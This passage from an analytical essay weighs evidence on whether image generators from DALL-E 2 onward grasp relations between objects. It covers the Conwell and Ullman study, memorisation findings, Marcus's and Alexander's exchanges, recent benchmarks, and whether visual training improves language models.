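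Conwell and Ullman used the first 18 images DALL-E 2 made for each prompt, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants saw ten prompts with their images and selected every image that matched. On average, they selected 22.2 percent of the images, with 16.9 percent for physical relations and 28.4 percent for agentic ones. Conwell and Ullman suspect that participants judged the agentic scenes more generously. A viewer who has just read "a robot helping a robot" can decide that a robot touching another might be helping it.

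*Touching* had the highest average score, 42 percent, but scores differed sharply between prompts. Participants accepted 87 percent of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11 percent for "a monkey touching an iguana". If DALL-E 2 had a general idea of touching that it could apply to any two things, these scores should be much closer. Conwell and Ullman's explanation is that a child with a bowl is usually touching it in the training data, so the model could succeed without using the word "touching" at all.

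The experiment didn't check this, but a simple test would be to ask for "a child and a bowl" and count how many of the pictures show the child touching the bowl. If close to 87 percent did, the word "touching" would have contributed almost nothing.

Conwell and Ullman acknowledge that it is hard to say what score would show understanding of a relation, so they compare each relation's score with three thresholds. All 15 relations scored significantly above 0 percent. Only *touching*, *helping* and *kicking* scored significantly above 25 percent, and none scored above 50. DALL-E 2 was therefore unreliable with every relation tested, but these comparisons can't establish how high a score understanding would require. Guessing would score 25 percent on a test with four possible answers, but drawing has no such baseline. Two objects placed at random will often be *near* each other and hardly ever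 *tied to* each other, so the same score means different things for different relations. The participants also didn't judge any human drawings of these scenes, so the study doesn't show how high a score is possible for something like a box on a knife.

Conwell and Ullman note that DALL-E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". They conclude that even the success probably came from the many pictures of spoons in cups, not from any grasp of *in* or *on*. Their argument has the same form and the same limit as Marcus's. It shows that the spoon in the cup is poor evidence of understanding, but not that the model understood nothing. The pair is also a less controlled comparison than the astronaut and the horse, because the preposition changes along with the order of the nouns, and a cup on a spoon is awkward to draw.

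DALL-E 2 may not have fully mastered individual nouns either, let alone the relations between them. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that the model breaks basic rules about which word in a sentence stands for which thing. The study's prompts were designed to bring out this fault, so they can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

### The daikon radish

The baby daikon radish in a tutu, one of the successes in Heaven's 2021 article, looks like a counterexample because its parts are all there and in the right places. Conwell and Ullman discuss a version in which the radish walks a poodle. They find the pictures "strikingly reasonable" but deny that they demonstrate compositionality, which requires a grasp of the rules that bind things together, including relations, as well as the ability to combine things that no one has seen together. The daikon prompt does little to test that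 grasp, since a tutu is something to wear and in most pictures of a walk the dog is the one on the leash. "A poodle in a tutu walking a baby daikon radish" would have been a better test.

In the 2021 article, Riedl suspected that DALL-E had memorized its daikon pictures from the internet, in which case they would not be evidence that it could combine concepts.

OpenAI later found some copying of training images by the internal models that preceded DALL-E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, its researchers generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from the training data and inspected by hand those that most resembled the originals. A few hundred, less than 1 percent, were true duplicates. Almost all of these were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times. The researchers then removed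 near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the data, and trained a new model, for which the same search found no copies.

This somewhat supports Riedl's suspicion, since a plain cartoon is close to the kind of picture OpenAI's models copied. But the copied pictures all had near-duplicates, and it seems unlikely that the internet had many drawings of radishes in tutus walking dogs. DALL-E may instead have learned a stock cartoon radish and added the tutu and the dog. A search for copies of whole pictures could easily miss that kind of borrowing.

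Copying also occurs in other companies' models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that researchers recovered near-identical copies of more than a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) still treats such copying as a problem to fix.

In August 2026, however, a study from MIT found that pictures from diffusion models trained on large datasets often can't be traced to any particular source. Gordon (2026), in *When AI art has no author*, describes the work of Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who asked what a model would have drawn if one item had been missing from its training data. Retraining a model for every missing item would take far too long. They therefore built a diffusion model out of many smaller parts, each trained on a different slice of the data, so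 that they could switch off every part that had seen a given item. For a picture *x*, let *x*₋ᵢ be the picture that the model makes without item *i*, and let *d* measure how much two pictures differ. The most that any single item could have mattered is then

*R*(*x*) = maxᵢ *d*(*x*, *x*₋ᵢ)

Dai and Gifford call this the counterfactual radius. According to MIT's account, they trained 24 such models on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, and the radius shrank steadily as the data grew. With enough data, they could often remove any one image, or every image by a given artist, and get the same picture. The result held when they checked it at small scale by training 1,282 separate models.

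This doesn't prove that large models don't copy. If a model reproduces a clock face that appears in a dozen versions, removing one version will change almost nothing, so the radius will be small even though the picture is plainly a copy. Removing all of an artist's work deals with part of this problem, but not with lookalikes by different people. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes that courts and technologists will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence.

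The study also has little bearing on the pictures that Riedl doubted, because the first DALL-E was not a diffusion model. It worked more like a language model, and it is still unclear whether the influence of single examples fades in the same way in large language models. Even proof that the radish was original would not refute Marcus's objection, because DALL-E 2's pictures of a monkey and an iguana may well have been original too, and people rejected 89 percent of them.

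## Have later models borne out what Heaven reported?

Heaven's articles include two claims that can be checked against later models. One is that pictures like the astronaut on the horse show AI's growing grasp of how things in the world fit together. The other is Sutskever's prediction that AI will understand language better once it can see what words mean.

### The 2022 prompts on DALL-E 3

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, cite Heaven's avocado article as an example of the praise such models get for combining things in new ways. They gave OpenAI's next model, DALL-E 3, the 75 relation prompts that Conwell and Ullman had written for DALL-E 2, rewording 25 because OpenAI's content rules blocked words like "kicking". GPT-4 sometimes rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it, so they repeated each request until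 the model used their exact words. People then selected the images that matched each prompt from a set of ten.

DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", raters accepted DALL-E 3's images more than 80 percent of the time on average, compared with less than 40 percent for DALL-E 2.

The improvement was smaller for unusual scenes. Fu and colleagues took 30 prompts and swapped the roles, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, and it fell most for "on", "in" and "chasing", where the order changes the meaning. It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", but reversing those prompts tests nothing, because a child near a bowl is also a bowl near a child. Agreement also changed little for "helping", though viewers may again have been generous about what counts as help.

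Fu and colleagues suspect that DALL-E 3 does worse on reversed prompts because such scenes are rare in its training data. To check this, they used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, and found a correlation of 0.09 between that likelihood and agreement. The correlation is significant by their test, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in rank. The test also treats 600 images as independent when they came from only 60 prompts. Lovering and Pavlick's count of real captions supports the same idea much better.

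Most prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", also got low agreement. Some drop is unavoidable even if combining relations causes no extra trouble, because a model that gets each relation right 70 percent of the time, independently, will get both right only 49 percent of the time. Low scores alone therefore can't show whether a model has trouble combining relations or is just unreliable with each one.

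### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would master compositionality within three years. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. The bettors chose five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", and allowed ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced a fully correct image.

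| Pictures from | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge, a data-labeling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the official judge, Gwern, agreed he had won |

Many of the 2022 pictures included everything in the prompt but put the lipstick on the astronaut, a failure of attribute binding. In September 2022, Alexander declared victory after counting three of Imagen's results as correct, but he withdrew the claim when Surge accepted only one.

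The terms were easier to meet than they sound. A model that got only one picture in ten right would still have had a 77 percent chance of winning. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, producing all five winning pictures on the first try. A model that was right half the time would do that only one time in 32.

Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this amounted to mastery. He mainly objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them or on many similar examples. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

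Marcus's own tests help show that memorized prompts can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, a request that resembles Alexander's prompts but was not one of them. The errors Marcus lists for the stage picture concern how many arms, heads or wheels something has, and he mentions no mistake about who was carrying what. By 2025 the model seems to have been better at relations between objects than at giving an object an abnormal number of parts.

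Alexander had also found an image that GPT-4o could not quite produce, of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He suggests the model is like a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admits he can't prove this. He thinks understanding is only matching deeper patterns, and that models are gradually approaching it. Marcus expects that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find simple prompts that these models get wrong.

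Ernest Davis, who had tested DALL-E 2 with Marcus in 2022, made a more careful comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025). He repeated 17 requests that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. ChatGPT had three tries at each, and Davis explained what was wrong after a failure. It failed 11 of the 17 in 2024 and four in July 2025. It still drew an airplane with both ordinary wings and eagle's wings, and could not get a bicycle chain right. It also failed the only new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

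Davis's verdict of "very substantially improved" is more persuasive because he is a long-standing critic. Marcus's worry about public prompts also applies here, since Davis's examples date from 2022. But the prompt for a rabbit with four ears was never as well known as the astronaut prompt, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI trained its model specifically to draw violins without bridges.

### The horse on the astronaut

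In *Image generation*, Marcus also returned to his best-known prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. He gave it to Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, three years after the first Imagen had failed at it, and all four attempts were wrong. Imagen 4 also put colors on the wrong blocks in the Berkeley laboratory's stack, another of his 2022 examples.

Ten months later, a newer model drew a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026), a software developer who tests models by asking for a pelican riding a bicycle, posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which the astronaut is also riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. The model added a road sign that nobody had asked for, which reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

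The picture proves that a model can now produce the scene, but one picture, with no count of failed attempts, is weak evidence of how reliably it does so. The prompt also gave more help than Marcus's had, because it described the characters with the words "balance on top of each other", which resemble the hint that had worked on the first Imagen, "on shoulders of". Both jokes are also famous, and a developer who wanted to fix one embarrassing failure would probably start with "a horse riding an astronaut". That prompt has become a stock test for researchers, and *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) includes it word for word among its sample prompts.

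### Tests of current models

Testing many unfamiliar prompts avoids most of these problems. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses 801 prompts, written with AI help and chosen to be as hard as possible. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. A vision model marks the relevant objects in each picture, for example by drawing a box around every die, and a program then counts or measures them. The results agreed with people's judgments on 95 percent of 365 questions.

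The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement. Counterfactual prompts, the closest of the nine categories to Marcus's reversed prompt, describe scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating the lowest score.

| System | All prompts | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o's image generator) | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
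| GPT-Image-2 (ChatGPT Images 2.0) | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 38.4 |

The model that put the horse on the astronaut met all the requirements of a hard counterfactual prompt about one time in seven. OpenAI's models improved with every release, as a reader of Heaven's articles would expect.

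These scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary prompts, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. On GenEval, an older test of a few objects with their colors and positions, the best score has risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) reports scores of 76.9 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 35.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on prompts with several relations. But GPT-Image-1.5 scores 6.0 on the GenOlympiad prompts. It is also unclear how well people would do on the GenOlympiad prompts. One requires the structural formula of a molecule written in chemical notation, which most people couldn't draw either.

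The last two rows of the table matter most for Heaven's question. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score more than doubled. The score rose most, from 6.5 to 55.8, on prompts that leave something to calculate, as with the dice. The image model could evidently draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what should be in them. But on perspective and other three-dimensional problems, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with rewriting.

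Marcus argued in 2022 that a model doesn't understand a sentence if a person has to reword it first. That objection is much weaker when the system does the rewording itself, because the system then has to interpret the original sentence. It deserves credit when the picture comes out right, though most of the credit belongs to the language model that reworded the sentence.

GPT-6 Astra draws pictures by writing a program instead of using an image generator. It beat every image model on this test, though its pictures scored lower for looks than GPT-Image-2.5's. How good a picture looks is therefore a poor guide to how well the system understood the request. DALL-E 2's 2022 astronaut picture impressed people largely because it could pass for a photograph.

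### Does seeing help with language?

Sutskever's prediction concerns the opposite direction, from pictures to language. Testing it requires two models that differ only in whether they have learned from images, and a task given purely in words.

In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) found two such pairs. The language models Qwen 2.5 and Mistral NeMo each have a version trained further to answer questions about images. The models have to count rectangles and trapeziums, given either a picture or the code that would draw it. Each line of code gives the coordinates of one edge, and the lines are shuffled. In one example, a corner of the trapezium measures about 75 degrees. Anyone looking at the picture can see that it isn't a right angle, but working that out from the coordinates takes some arithmetic. A model that could picture the shapes from the code should have an advantage.

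The models with vision had no such advantage. They did well when they saw the picture, but with only the code they did about as badly as the versions that had never seen an image. Giving the models worked examples and letting them reason step by step did not change this comparison. Singh and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the code and found no more information about the shapes in the models with vision than in those without it.

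They then tried another form of training, in which they gave one copy of the Qwen model both the picture and the code, and trained a second copy to reproduce the first one's internal representations from the code alone. They never gave the second copy the right counts, but it got better at the counting task, even with more shapes than in its training examples. So learning from pictures can improve how a model handles text, but the usual way of adding vision doesn't do this. The improvement is for one artificial task, and the training used the same sort of shapes.

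A broader set of text tests gave similar results. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which two vision-language models received extra training meant to help them use images better, then took tests of mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Seven of the eight scores changed by less than half a point. The eighth, one model's score for choosing a sensible continuation, rose from 54.78 to 56.14, but the other model's score on that test hardly changed. Both models could already process images, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare with models that had no visual training.

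Some evidence also supports Sutskever's view. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas called "Visual grounding helps learn word meanings in low-data regimes". The low-data condition is important because a small child who has heard few sentences about avocados may learn a lot from seeing one, while a model that has read most of the internet has much less left to learn from the picture.

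Sutskever imagined a model learning from language and vision together, as people do, and none of these experiments quite tests that. Singh and colleagues studied models that learned language first and had vision added afterward. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes a model closer to his idea, trained on online images and text together. A fair test would require training a second GPT-4o without the images, which would be enormously expensive, and OpenAI's announcement contains no such comparison.

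The announcement does describe a benefit in the other direction, with GPT-4o using what it learned from text to make better pictures. OpenAI reports that the model can handle 10 to 20 objects in a scene, while other systems struggle with five to eight. Ramesh and Dhariwal, whom Heaven quoted, are among those credited. Together with the gains from rewritten prompts, these results suggest that language has so far helped models make pictures more than pictures have helped them with language.

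Models also remain worse at visual perception than at language. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average was 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

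The 73 percent figure partly reflects the exam's mix of questions, and the exam doesn't test image generation. But these models can do advanced mathematics and still miscount mugs, so much of what they do with language can't require accurate vision. Accurate vision could still improve their use of language about how things look and move, and the shape-counting experiment gives some reason to expect that.

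### Heaven in 2024

Heaven returned to machine understanding in *What is AI?* (2024), a long article about the arguments over language models. It includes a 2020 argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander describes a coconut catapult and asks the octopus to build one, it can't, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

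This sounds like the gap Heaven had hoped pictures might fill when he wrote in 2021. A picture of a catapult would help the octopus, but as Heaven explains their view, meaning also includes a speaker's reason for saying something, and a captioned photograph of an avocado rarely shows why someone would mention one. On that account, grounding in images supplies only part of what is missing.

The article also describes an early case of drawing with code. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, had GPT-4 write code to add a horn to a cartoon unicorn, and took its success as a sign of reasoning. Other researchers found that the public version could draw a passable unicorn but couldn't rotate it by 90 degrees. As with the astronaut, changing the request slightly showed more about the model's abilities than the original picture did.

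At the end, Heaven says he doesn't think AI is humanlike, and he believes that people are "hardwired to see intelligence in things that behave in certain ways", whether or not it is there. He agrees with Ellie Pavlick, co-author of the study of Stable Diffusion's captions, who dislikes treating understanding as a yes-or-no question. He recalls writing in 2020, before either of the articles on DALL-E, that the greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists, and says he still thinks so.
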